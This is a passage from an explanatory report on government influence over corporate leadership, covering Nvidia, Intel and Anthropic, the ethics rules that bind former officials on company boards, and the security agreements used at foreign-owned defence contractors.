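Governance experts were mostly scathing. Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that it was "crazy" to bow to pressure and bring back someone who had hurt the company's reputation, and that shareholders should demand a new board. Peter Cohan of Babson College thought the directors should have listened to Trump's request and stuck to their position. He said that by giving in, they had taught Huang that he could do anything he wanted. CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* also reports concern that the reversal casts doubt on the company's willingness to enforce its own rules.

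These critics are right about the process, but they overlook how much stockholders stood to lose. It would have been awkward to tell stockholders that, to look independent, the board had kept out the man they wanted. The timing of the decision is harder to defend. The directors could have made Huang's return depend on the result of their investigation, or asked the government to put its assessment in writing. If they got anything in writing, they have not published it.

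Trump defended the directors, telling CNBC that some other board would have fought him and this would have been a disaster. He did not say what kind of disaster, and no report describes a threat to punish Nvidia. But the company's directors would have known how much business he could affect.

Members of both parties in Congress objected at once. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked which officials had provided the input. Three House committees, all led by Republicans, arranged to interview Huang on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel the next day. At a public Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang apologised for falling short of the company's standards and said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

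Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official told the hearing the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. This supports the assurance about criminal charges, but not independently, since the official's department answers to Blanche, who gave that assurance. It is weak evidence for the other assurance, because a person can be a security risk without having committed a crime. The senators indicated that they would keep investigating.

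### Intel in 2025

Fifteen months earlier, Trump had tried and failed to push out Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of Intel, the largest American maker of computer processors. Tan, a veteran investor with stakes in many Chinese technology companies, had taken the job in March 2025. In July, Cadence Design Systems, which he had once led, agreed to plead guilty to selling chip design tools to a Chinese military university. Prosecutors did not charge Tan. In early August, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chair to ask about Tan's ties to China.

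On 7 August Trump wrote that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". This demand was far blunter than anything he later said publicly to Nvidia's board, and it also rested on a suspicion about China. Intel's shares fell about 3% that day. Tan told employees that people were spreading misinformation about his past roles and that the board supported his work.

Tan went to the White House four days later, and Trump praised him afterward. On 22 August Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake, for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. Trump said that day that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the United States $10 billion.

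Trump's account makes it sound as if Tan kept his job in exchange for the stake. Intel had other reasons to agree, since it was losing money and wanted the grants without their conditions. Nobody has published evidence of an explicit trade. But a chief executive whom the president has just told to resign negotiates from a weak position, and his interest in keeping the job may differ from the stockholders' interest in a good price. Intel sold the government new shares at $20.47 when its stock was trading at nearly $25.

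The terms give the government little power over Intel's leadership. Intel describes the ownership as passive, with no board seat and no rights to information or governance beyond a stockholder's vote. The government agreed to vote as the board recommends, with limited exceptions. It also received a warrant to buy up to 5% more of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip manufacturing business.

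In an ordinary election of directors, about a tenth of Intel's votes now go to whoever the board nominates. The government thus made it slightly harder for unhappy stockholders to replace the directors who employ Tan, two weeks after demanding his resignation.

Intel's situation differed from Nvidia's in several ways. Intel's directors had no vacancy to fill, and President Trump wanted them to act against Tan, whom they had chosen five months before. Investors did not press them to dismiss Tan, and Trump could withdraw his objection after a single meeting. At Nvidia, the president, the investors and the founders all wanted the same thing, and the board had already changed its mind about Huang once.

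### Anthropic in 2026

The administration pressed Anthropic harder and for longer than it pressed either chipmaker, but it seems not to have asked for a new chief executive. The dispute began over contract terms, with Anthropic seeking assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any such limits, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 27 February to back down. When Dario Amodei refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

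Such a designation keeps a supplier out of military systems, including those that contractors build. The government usually applies it to companies with links to hostile states. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the government had used two laws. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one of the designations in March, and in August the court found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

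The government won the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

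The appeals court's reasoning matters for the choice of chief executive, though the case was not about that. If a company's control over its models can make the company a risk, the government's view of that risk may depend on who exercises the control. An official could one day tell Anthropic's directors that the designation would be easier to lift under a different chief executive, though there is no sign that anyone has done so.

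A second confrontation came in June, when Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic and the company took down its Fable and Mythos models as a result, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. The controls amounted to a licensing system, which Axios thought could eventually cover other labs. Amazon had taken concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent. The government later let the models return, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable.

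As with Nvidia, officials disagreed. Hegseth was openly contemptuous of Anthropic. People familiar with the administration described Bessent as more reasonable, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, helped reopen communication after Bessent raised concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought Bessent's department had become too involved.

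Some of the hostility was personal. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, publicly called Amodei a liar with a God complex. Directors at another company might have taken such an attack as a cue to replace their chief executive. But officials' public demands were about what Anthropic would allow its customers to do and who could use its models. Replacing Amodei would not have satisfied the Pentagon unless the contract terms also changed, and he could have changed them himself.

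Tan's and Huang's cases were different because the suspicion was about them personally. A change of policy at Nvidia could not have resolved doubts about what Alice Huang wanted. A government is probably most likely to press for a new leader when it distrusts the current leader's ties or has decided that the company will never change course under that leader. Anthropic's dispute could still become a case of the second kind.

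Despite the pressure, Amodei was still in charge when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, after it had lost in the appeals court and while the designation was in force. The company's voting arrangements also make him hard to remove without the other founders' support, so investors who might have preferred a chief executive with better relations in Washington had no easy way to replace him.

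### How outside pressure works

Security assessments give officials their most distinctive form of influence, because the board can't obtain them elsewhere or check them. Nvidia's directors could not get a second opinion on American signals intelligence the way a bank can on a company's accounts. Officials can sway a decision without lying, by choosing which agency answers the board's question or by declining to answer it. If the administration had stayed silent that weekend, the suspicion about Huang would have remained, and reinstating him would have looked reckless.

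Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, but the company must have selected that expert with reasonable care. Government officials who call directors probably do not qualify, because the company did not select them. Even so, a court would be unlikely to blame the directors for believing the attorney general. A stockholder who sued would probably ask why the directors had not waited for their own committee.

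The leak of Rubio's memo shows the same influence working in the other direction, since an official with access to secrets can damage a chief executive without speaking to a director. Intelligence about Huang helped end his first term as chief executive, whether or not the leaker intended that. The leaker may have been an official who wanted Huang gone, one who objected to selling chips to China, or someone with a grudge against Rubio, who was "mortified" that the memo came out under his name, according to an ally.

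Contracts and licences work more slowly, by affecting the company's income. The government buys little from Nvidia compared with private customers, but it decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Under an earlier deal, it also took 15% of the revenue from sales of some older chips there. The government used both contracts and export controls with Anthropic, cutting off military business in the spring and controlling exports in the summer. Lost income can turn directors against a chief executive even if no official has suggested a replacement.

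This kind of pressure can also be challenged in court, unlike private advice to a director. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them to punish or suppress speech. An official who threatened Anthropic's contracts unless it dismissed Amodei for his public statements could well violate that rule. Trump's demand at Intel concerned business ties, not speech, and he stated no penalty for refusing.

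An investigation can put pressure on a chief executive for years, and the government can ease that pressure by saying it expects no charges, but such a statement offers limited protection. Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, reports Trump's claim that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. That describes the evidence prosecutors had in November 2026. It does not bind the next attorney general, and prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges. It also does not bind other authorities. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, has reportedly opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia misled investors, and California's attorney general is conducting his own investigation.

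Equity has so far mattered least for the choice of leader. When the government took its stake in Intel, it promised to support the board, and at 9.9% it could not have outvoted the other stockholders anyway. A larger stake with unrestricted votes would matter more, as would the stakes in AI laboratories that some people now propose. Still, ownership gives the government a financial reason to care who is in charge, and it gives a president a pretext for calling the company.

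Public statements take the least effort and reach investors at once. They can also fail publicly, as Trump's order to Tan did. His statements about Huang worked better, partly because investors already believed what he said and partly because the private assurances followed. From a statement alone, the board mainly learns what the president wants. The directors have to guess what he will do if they refuse, and because he controls licences and prosecutions, he doesn't have to state the consequences.

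Only current officials hold these powers. Paul Nakasone, as a former official, could not give OpenAI's board an official assurance about Altman, lift a designation or close an investigation. He can call people who could, although federal law restricts some contact by former officials with their old departments on a company's behalf.

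## What rules bind former officials who join company boards?

American law restricts former officials' contacts with the government much more than their power inside a company. When Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board, he could not lawfully ask the National Security Agency for something on the company's behalf, but he could vote on whether to keep Sam Altman as chief executive.

The rules are meant to stop former officials from exploiting old friendships, serving officials from doing favours for future employers, and companies from profiting from inside information, according to *Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations* (Levine, Barna and colleagues, 2024), a study that Congress ordered and the Pentagon sponsored. These aims all protect the government's decisions. A company's board has to rely on the duty of loyalty to protect its own decisions from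 government influence.

### Looking for a job while still in office

Section 208 of the federal criminal code applies to officials still in government. They may not take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that affects their own finances, or those of close family or an organisation they serve as a director or employee. Since 1962 the ban has also covered any organisation with which they are negotiating for a job.

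Ethics regulations extend the ban to earlier contacts. Suppose a company's chair emails a general to ask whether she would join the board after she retires. Until she turns the offer down, she must stay out of any decision that affects the company, such as whether to renew its contract. She may keep talking to the chair and take the seat when she retires.

Section 208 is narrow because almost any company might one day hire almost any official. Levine and colleagues point out that if it covered every possible employer, officials could hardly decide anything. But this means it does not cover an official who is generous to a whole industry in the hope that some company in it will be grateful.

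The same section helps explain why Paul Christiano promised to recuse himself from OpenAI matters in his government job. He is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, which is a large shareholder in OpenAI. So without a waiver, he could commit a crime by working on a government matter that affected the company's finances.

A government purchasing rule can keep a former official from taking a paid board seat. According to *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, someone who held certain buying jobs, or made certain decisions worth more than $10 million to a contractor, may not accept pay from that contractor for a year as an employee, officer, director or consultant. They may work for a division or affiliate that makes a different product.

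Some officials who worked on large purchases must also get a written opinion from a Pentagon ethics lawyer before they accept pay from a contractor in their first two years after leaving government. The lawyer has 30 days to reply, and the contractor may not knowingly pay these former officials without first checking that they have the opinion.

### Contacts with the old department

Section 207 forbids former officials to represent anyone else to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or a lawsuit, in which they participated personally and substantially. The ban lasts as long as the matter does. If the matter was only pending under their responsibility during their last year in government, the ban lasts two years.

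Senior officials also have a one-year cooling-off period, during which they may not contact their old department on someone else's behalf to influence it on any matter. In some cases this covers only the part of the department where they served. According to NIH's *One-Year Cooling Off Period for Senior Employees*, the ban applies to generals, admirals and officials paid on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top appointees. Cabinet members have to wait two years, during which they also may not lobby Executive Schedule officials in any department. Presidents Obama, Trump (in his first term) and Biden each added an ethics pledge with further limits for political appointees.

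Section 207 does not stop a former official from joining a board, voting at its meetings or giving advice behind the scenes. GAO explains that someone who ran a contract for the government can help the contractor with that same contract, as long as they do not contact the agency or share non-public information. A retired general can therefore tell a chief executive whom to call at the Pentagon and what that person will worry about, and the chief executive can then make the call.

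The condition about non-public information may be weaker than GAO suggests. Levine and colleagues note that the general ban on using such information for private benefit applies to current officials and has no equivalent for former ones. Other laws protect trade secrets and contractors' bids, and former officials must still keep classified information secret, but these rules may not cover what a former official knows about internal budget plans.

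Section 207 also does not cover the conversations that matter most to the choice of a chief executive. A director is allowed to listen if an old colleague at an intelligence agency calls to say the agency would prefer someone else in charge. The director would violate the section only by using a call during the restricted period to press the agency for something on the company's behalf.

### The longer ban on lobbying

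Senator John McCain was behind a stricter rule, section 1045 of the defence act for 2018. It took effect on 12 December 2017, according to *Strict New DOD Revolving Door Prohibitions Effective Now*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Generals and admirals with three or four stars, and civilians of equivalent rank, may not engage in "lobbying activities" on defence matters for two years after they leave. The ban lasts one year for officers with one or two stars.

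Section 1045 also covers contacts about defence with senior officials outside the Pentagon. It takes its terms from a law on registering lobbyists, so it applies to four kinds of subject and has nineteen exceptions. Whether a former general can legally call an official may depend on how that official got the job.

McCain also wanted to stop some of the behind-the-scenes help that section 207 allows. Experts quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon looks to undo parts of revolving door law* (2020) said he wanted to keep former officials from doing the preparation for someone else's meeting or call. Section 1045 therefore covers planning, research and other background work that supports lobbying.

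Levine and colleagues report that Pentagon lawyers apply this part only to lobbying of agencies outside defence, which leaves little of it in force. On their reading, a retired general may help a company prepare for a meeting at the Pentagon but not for a lobbying meeting on a defence matter at the Treasury, even though she probably knows more people at the Pentagon. Either way, she can join the company's board and vote on its chief executive, because neither is lobbying the government.

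### Nakasone and Driscoll

Nakasone left government in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board in June. Dan Driscoll stepped down as secretary of the Army in September 2026, and OpenAI announced in November that it had hired him as an adviser. The table assumes that the restrictions began when each man left.

| Restriction | Nakasone | Driscoll |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting his old department for someone else, on any subject (section 207) | Until February 2025 | Until September 2027 |
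| Representing someone on a specific matter that was under his responsibility in his last year (section 207) | Until February 2026 | Until September 2028 |
| Lobbying senior officials on defence matters (section 1045) | Until February 2026 | Until September 2028 |
| Representing someone on a specific matter he worked on himself (section 207) | As long as the matter lasts | As long as the matter lasts |

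The two-year lobbying ban clearly applied to Nakasone because he was a four-star general. It almost certainly applies to Driscoll too. Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon's instructions on section 1045 cover "very senior civilian equivalents" of generals, and Driscoll, as the Army's civilian head, outranked all of its generals.

The rules did not require Nakasone to wait before joining OpenAI's board unless he had made one of the large purchasing decisions in its favour, and there is no public sign that he did. Section 208 affected the appointment only if he and OpenAI discussed the post before he left government. In that case, he had to stay out of official decisions affecting the company's finances from their first discussion onward.

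For his first eight months as a director, Nakasone could not approach his old agencies for OpenAI on any subject. For the next year, he could not lobby senior officials on defence. During that year, in June 2025, OpenAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Under the Pentagon's reading of section 1045, he could lawfully advise his colleagues on how to win it but could not argue for it with senior officials. No evidence suggests he did either. He had a full vote on the board throughout. By December 2026, only the permanent ban and his duty to keep secrets remained.

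The rules did not require Driscoll to wait either, although he moved twice as fast. Part of his job is to help OpenAI's teams understand what national security institutions need, and section 207 permits that kind of advice. The limits on contacting the Pentagon also do not stop him from meeting an allied defence ministry. But another part of section 207 forbids him, for a year, to help a foreign government influence US government decisions.

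Driscoll may also face restrictions on matters he handled in office. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network. Driscoll was running the Army at the time. If he participated personally and substantially in that agreement, he is permanently barred from representing OpenAI to the government on it. The reports on his hiring do not suggest that he did.

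As Army secretary, Driscoll pushed to replace custom-built military software with commercial products (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). That policy could help OpenAI, but it could also help thousands of other companies, and the permanent ban covers only matters between specific parties. Gwanhoo Lee, who chairs the information technology department at American University's business school, thought the new job could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. The two-month gap makes those concerns reasonable, but it is not evidence that Driscoll broke a rule.

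Constantin also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Driscoll attended law school with Vice President JD Vance. Section 207's one-year limit covers Driscoll's old department, not the vice president's office, and section 1045 covers only defence matters. Neither rule would therefore stop him from talking to Vance about civilian AI policy or about who should run an AI company. Vance's calls to Nvidia's directors show that this connection could matter, though nothing suggests that Driscoll has used it this way.

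### How many officials move, and who checks

GAO matched Pentagon personnel records with tax and company data and found that, in 2019, 14 large contractors were paying 1,718 former senior or purchasing officials who had recently left the Pentagon, as employees, consultants or directors. That was less than 2% of the roughly 100,000 such officials who left between 2014 and 2019. Only 102 had been senior officials, including 75 generals and admirals. Most of the 1,718 worked for weapons makers, including 315 at Raytheon.

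An earlier GAO report found 2,435 such people at 52 contractors in 2006, but the samples are too different to show a trend. *Three Steps to Help Stop the Pentagon's Revolving Door*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, focuses on high-ranking people. It counts 380 who moved to private companies between 2008 and 2018 and soon became lobbyists, directors or executives, or took similar jobs.

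In newer figures from Levine and colleagues, about 2% of former senior defence officials worked for the ten largest contractors and a quarter for the largest hundred. Roughly a third worked for charities, think tanks, universities and similar bodies, and two-thirds for other employers, such as small consulting firms and companies new to defence. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because many people have several jobs. Nakasone is one of them. Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* describes him as the founding director of a security institute there and a research professor. Studies of only the biggest weapons makers would miss most of these moves, including those to AI companies.

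Much less is known about whether former officials obey the rules. GAO found only a handful of reported violations by former defence personnel over a decade. In one case, a court put a former Air Force captain on probation because he had sought government business for his new employer after an ethics lawyer warned him in writing not to. But the Pentagon's inspector general did not count violations, alleged or confirmed, and did not investigate every allegation, so the low number could reflect good behaviour or weak enforcement.

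Companies do not always know whom the rules cover. Ten contractors told GAO that they employed 816 such people, while the government's records showed 1,149. On GAO's recommendation, the Pentagon has since September 2022 required bidders to state that, to the best of their knowledge, certain former officials comply with the rules, including section 1045. *Representation Relating to Compensation of Former DoD Officials* (2022) covers only people who are expected to work on the resulting contract, so a director who only attends board meetings would normally fall outside it.

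### Theranos

Following these rules does not make someone a good director. Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and told investors its machines could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. A decade later its directors included former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former defence secretary William Perry, a retired admiral, and retired Marine general James Mattis.

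Mattis met Holmes while he commanded American forces in the Middle East, and pushed for a military trial of her device. When he retired in 2013, an ethics lawyer advised him that he could not represent Theranos in trying to sell the device to the armed forces. He joined the board the same year. The advice limited his influence on the Pentagon but did not help him judge whether the device worked.

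In October 2015, the journalist John Carreyrou reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines. The directors did not remove Elizabeth Holmes, who remained chief executive until prosecutors charged her with fraud in 2018. A jury convicted her in 2022.

Theranos's directors had plenty of experience, but little of it was relevant. Two of them, the former senator Bill Frist and the epidemiologist William Foege, were doctors, but most had spent their careers in the military, diplomacy, politics or business. They also trusted Holmes. Shultz's grandson Tyler, who worked at the company, warned him in 2014 that its tests were unreliable, but Shultz believed Holmes. Mattis testified at her trial that he eventually no longer knew what to believe about Theranos.

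Theranos is weaker evidence that former generals are too timid to dismiss a chief executive. Holmes held about 99% of the stockholders' votes, a larger share than Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta, so she could have replaced any directors who turned against her. An earlier board, made up mainly of investors and business people, also failed to remove her. According to Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood*, its members decided in 2008 to replace her, but she talked them out of it in about two hours.

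Nakasone's expertise suits OpenAI better than Mattis's suited Theranos, because foreign spies are a real danger to an AI company. It would help him judge whether Altman was protecting the company's models. To judge whether Altman was spending too much on computing power, he would depend on management and the other directors, much as Mattis depended on Holmes.

### Eric Schmidt

Eric Schmidt was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, when he became chair of the Defense Innovation Board in 2016. The board is a group of outside experts who advise the defence secretary. Schmidt stepped down as Alphabet's executive chairman in early 2018 and left its board of directors in June 2019, but he continued to advise the Pentagon until 2020. He owned billions of dollars' worth of Alphabet shares.

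Section 208 applies to part-time advisers too, so Schmidt had to stay out of the Pentagon's decisions about Google. He said he was not allowed to be briefed on the company's work for the department. From 2017, that work included Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees protested, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract.

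Recusal could deal with a single contract like Maven, but Schmidt's advice was harder to separate from his company's interests. His group urged the Pentagon to invest in AI and modern software, which Google sells. Section 208 covers matters that affect particular companies or a narrow group of them, so it generally allows broad policy advice. Schmidt could follow the rules and still advise the government to spend more in a market where he had a fortune at stake. But the Pentagon wanted his advice because he had helped build one of the leading companies in that market.

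The same difficulty can arise on the company's side. When Alphabet's directors discussed military work, one of them, Schmidt, was also advising the Pentagon, the customer. A recusal at the Pentagon like Christiano's at the Commerce Department would not have kept him out of the board's discussion. However, there is no sign that the Pentagon used him to influence who ran the company. Larry Page handed the job of chief executive to Sundar Pichai in December 2019, after Schmidt had left the board, and Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin controlled most of the votes.

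### The case for letting former officials serve

Officers often have to retire in middle age, and political appointees lose their jobs when the administration changes. If they could not then work in the field they know best, fewer capable people would join the government. The government also gains from their later careers. Interviewees told Levine and colleagues that former officials act as translators between the armed forces and industry, and that many companies would never enter the defence market without them. Many of these interviewees were former officials themselves, so they had a personal interest in the answer.

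Levine and colleagues found no measurable effect of the rules on whether senior staff stayed at the Pentagon, and they found no data to measure the effect on recruitment. But their interviews gave fairly strong anecdotal evidence that the rules had put off civilians with specialised skills, the kind of people the government needs in order to understand AI.

In 2026 the Pentagon used similar arguments when it asked Congress to weaken section 1045. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more* describes a proposal to limit the two-year ban to the agency or office where former officials worked and to drop the restriction on behind-the-scenes help. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, called the Pentagon's reasoning a "cop-out" and said former officials already dodge cooling-off periods by working as consultants.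 A similar attempt failed in 2020, and Congress was still considering the new defence bill in early December. If the change passed and applied to Driscoll, he could lobby other parts of the Pentagon from September 2027 and the Army a year later.

The case for allowing former officials on boards is stronger than the case for letting them lobby sooner. A director can explain how an intelligence agency reaches its judgements, or notice that a chief executive has neglected security, without contacting the government. Nvidia's board had no former official with this expertise when it weighed the White House's assurance about Jensen Huang. A longer cooling-off period would not have helped the board, and a ban on board seats would have excluded some of the people best able to question that assurance.

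## How do defence and telecommunications firms use government-approved directors?

The rules on former officials let a company put almost anyone on its board, but a foreign-owned company that does secret work for the US government must usually accept directors who need the government's approval. It can't easily remove these directors, most of whom are retired officers or intelligence officials. *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (Verstein, 2018) reports that 393 companies had such arrangements in about 2015, including the American operations of Rolls-Royce, BAE Systems and Siemens.

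### The problem with a foreign owner

Suppose a foreign firm buys a company that makes radar for the US Navy. The new owner can elect the board, and the board can appoint a chief executive who will pass radar designs abroad or neglect the Navy's orders. The government could refuse to buy from foreign-owned companies, but it would then lose some good suppliers.

During the Second World War the government took over such companies. At General Dyestuff, a chemicals company, the official in charge of enemy property removed 80% of the board as fronts for German interests, including the president, Ernst Halbach. According to Verstein, the replacements knew too little about dyes and the company struggled. Although the government controlled the company completely, it still needed Halbach and brought him back as a "special consultant". He ran the business in practice and earned more than the chief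 executive.

Today's rules let a foreign owner keep its stake but limit its influence. They are set out in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is Part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations. They apply if a foreign interest could use its power over a company's management to gain access to secrets or harm classified work. The power to influence the choice of a single director can be enough. The company must then agree a remedy with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the part of the Pentagon that supervises most contractors with access to secrets. Corporate Compliance Insights noted that the agency has broad discretion over what to demand.

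### Four remedies

When a foreign shareholder cannot elect a director, the lightest remedy is a board resolution, which adds no one to the board. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British national with 10% of the voting stock. The directors identify the shareholder, certify that he will have no access to classified information, and confirm this every year.

A *security control agreement* applies when a shareholder, such as a Danish corporation with a 25% stake, has the right to a board seat but does not control the company. The company must have at least one outside director, a US citizen with a security clearance and no earlier connection to the company or the shareholder. The shareholder's representative, the "inside director", stays on the board but may not see classified information.

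If the foreign owner controls the company, the agency may accept a *special security agreement*. The owner still has a say in the business but cannot have a majority on the board. DCSA's standard board has three outside directors, one or two cleared officers of the company, and one or two inside directors. The government may also have to decide, case by case, whether giving the company the most sensitive kinds of secrets is in the national interest.

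Under a proxy agreement, the strictest remedy, the owner hands its votes to three US citizens with security clearances. These proxy holders join the board and elect its other members. A voting trust works almost the same way, except that the owner also gives up legal title to the shares.

| Remedy | Foreign shareholder's position | Government-approved directors | Shareholder's say over the chief executive |
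|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Cannot elect a director | None | Only through its ordinary votes as a stockholder |
| Security control agreement | Has a board seat but no control | At least one | Its director votes with the others |
| Special security agreement | Controls the company | Usually three, and more than the owner's own | Its directors vote, but in a minority |
| Proxy agreement | Controls the company | Three, who elect the rest | None |

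A proxy agreement lets the owner block a merger, a sale of most of the business, a pledge of its assets or shares, a dissolution or a bankruptcy filing. It doesn't let the owner block the choice of chief executive, which mattered a good deal to at least one buyer. In 1992 Thomson-CSF, which was mostly owned by the French state, agreed to pay $450 million for the missile division of the bankrupt American company LTV. It expected a special security agreement, but the Pentagon pressed for a proxy agreement.

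According to Verstein, Thomson wanted a say in the pay and retention of the division's chief executive, and the right to approve budgets and acquisitions. It withdrew, and the next-best offer was $385 million. The $65 million difference doesn't reflect only the value of the right to choose a chief executive, since Thomson lost other rights too and may have had its own reasons for valuing the missile technology.

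### Who chooses the directors, and who can remove them

The owner or the company proposes outside directors and the first proxy holders, and the agency approves or rejects them. Once they are in place, the owner loses most of its power over them. To remove an outside director, the company needs the agency's consent and a successor whom the agency accepts. A former senior official told Verstein that a good reason for removal would be something "like literally never showing up to a board meeting". The official could not recall any removals in five years.

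Proxy holders are even harder to remove. The owner can dismiss one only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and must give the agency twenty days' notice. When a proxy holder leaves, the others choose the replacement, and the owner can reject only three candidates. By contrast, OpenAI's Foundation can replace Paul Nakasone on the company's board at any time.

Every company with one of the three stricter remedies must also have a government security committee. Its members are the outside directors or proxy holders and any company officers on the board who hold clearances. The committee makes sure the company protects its secrets, investigates violations and meets the agency at least once a year. It cannot appoint or dismiss the chief executive.

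Two of the committee's duties still affect the chief executive. Management needs the committee chair's agreement to replace the facility security officer, who supervises the protection of secrets. Without that agreement, a chief executive can't dismiss the employee best placed to report on him. The chair's annual report to the agency must also list changes among key managers and the reasons for them, so a board that dismisses its chief executive will have to explain the decision to the Pentagon.

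Official documents differ slightly on whom these directors serve. The *Guidelines for Trustees, Proxy Holders and Outside Directors* (2009), which DCSA issued under its former name, the Defense Security Service, say they are expected to represent US national security interests. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* tells them to serve the company's best interests in a way consistent with national security. A contract template that Verstein obtained goes furthest, allowing outside directors to meet their duties to the company only in ways they believe serve the national interest. Directors must therefore accept the kind of divided loyalty that Delaware courts distrust, though it is doubtful that a contract can set aside Delaware law.

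### The chief executive's security clearance

A company of any nationality needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified information. To get and keep one, the company must have three people with personal clearances at the same level: the facility security officer, the official in charge of watching for insider threats, and the "senior management official", who is accountable for running the operation. In a company with a single business, the senior management official is normally the chief executive.

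The rules place the board's chair in a wider group of people who can influence management, rather than among the named security officials. The agency can require the chair to hold a clearance or let the board exclude him or her from classified matters. Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner's representatives may not chair the board. BAE's American company chose Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, as its chair in 2012.

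A new chief executive without a security clearance can start work while the government decides whether to grant one. Until then, the board formally excludes them from access to secrets, and a cleared employee takes over their security duties. If the government refuses the clearance or later withdraws it, the company has to find another senior management official or risk its own clearance. The government can invalidate the company's clearance, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts and lets it continue existing ones only if the customer agrees. The government can also revoke the clearance and take back the classified material.

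The government can make a board choose between its chief executive and the company's classified business by denying or revoking the executive's security clearance, but it cannot dismiss the executive this way. For a company that makes only submarine parts, that amounts to a veto. A company with many other customers can give up the contracts or move them into a subsidiary with its own cleared manager, since the government assesses parents and subsidiaries separately. The executive has little protection if the motive is political, because courts have been very reluctant to question clearance decisions since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

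In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke the security clearance of Chris Krebs, who had run the government's cybersecurity agency and had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The order also suspended the clearances of his colleagues at SentinelOne, the security company where he was an executive. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances. Krebs resigned a week later, saying the fight was his and not the company's. He was not the chief executive, and nobody has shown that the board pushed him out. Still, the case suggests that officials can make an executive a burden even to a company that does little classified work.

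The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2024 that Elon Musk held a top-secret clearance but had no access to some of SpaceX's most sensitive programmes. The company's lawyers had advised against applying for more access because the government might refuse. Musk stayed in charge, although some of his employees knew secrets that he was not cleared to know.

### What uncleared directors may not hear

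Boards exclude a director from classified information by passing a formal resolution stating that the named director does not need it, will not receive it, and can be kept away from it in practice. A narrower version covers only the higher levels, such as top secret. For a permanent exclusion, the resolution must also state that the director's position does not enable them to harm the company's work on classified contracts.

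A director who lacks a security clearance and is excluded from secret work still votes on who will be chief executive, and the chief executive strongly influences how seriously the company takes security. One uncleared vote among ten may not matter much, but if most of the directors are uncleared, people who know nothing about the secret work choose the person who runs it.

Suppose a director learns in a classified briefing that the chief executive has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer. Under company law, directors are expected to tell the board anything important to its decision, but telling an uncleared colleague would be a crime. Even a cleared colleague may not be entitled to hear it, because access also requires a need for that particular information. The contracting rules do not cover how the board should vote in this situation.

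The director can ask the agency to provide an unclassified summary or to clear more board members. If the matter concerns the company's own classified work, the cleared directors on the security committee may be able to examine it and advise the rest of the board. Otherwise the director can only say that there is a serious problem he can't describe. Honest colleagues would find this claim hard to assess, and a director who wanted the chief executive removed for other reasons could make the same claim.

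The government may learn of a problem with the chief executive before the uncleared directors do. A contractor must report suspicious contacts and any adverse information about employees with a clearance, including the chief executive, but it is not allowed to report rumours.

Secrecy can also work in the chief executive's favour. Joseph Nacchio, who ran the telecommunications company Qwest, stood trial in 2007 for selling shares while he knew the company would probably miss its targets. He wanted to argue that he had been optimistic because he expected secret government contracts that others at Qwest did not know about. The court kept most of that evidence out, and the jury convicted him. Whether or not he was telling the truth, directors without access to those contracts could not have tested his forecasts at the time.

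### Sprint and Admiral Mullen

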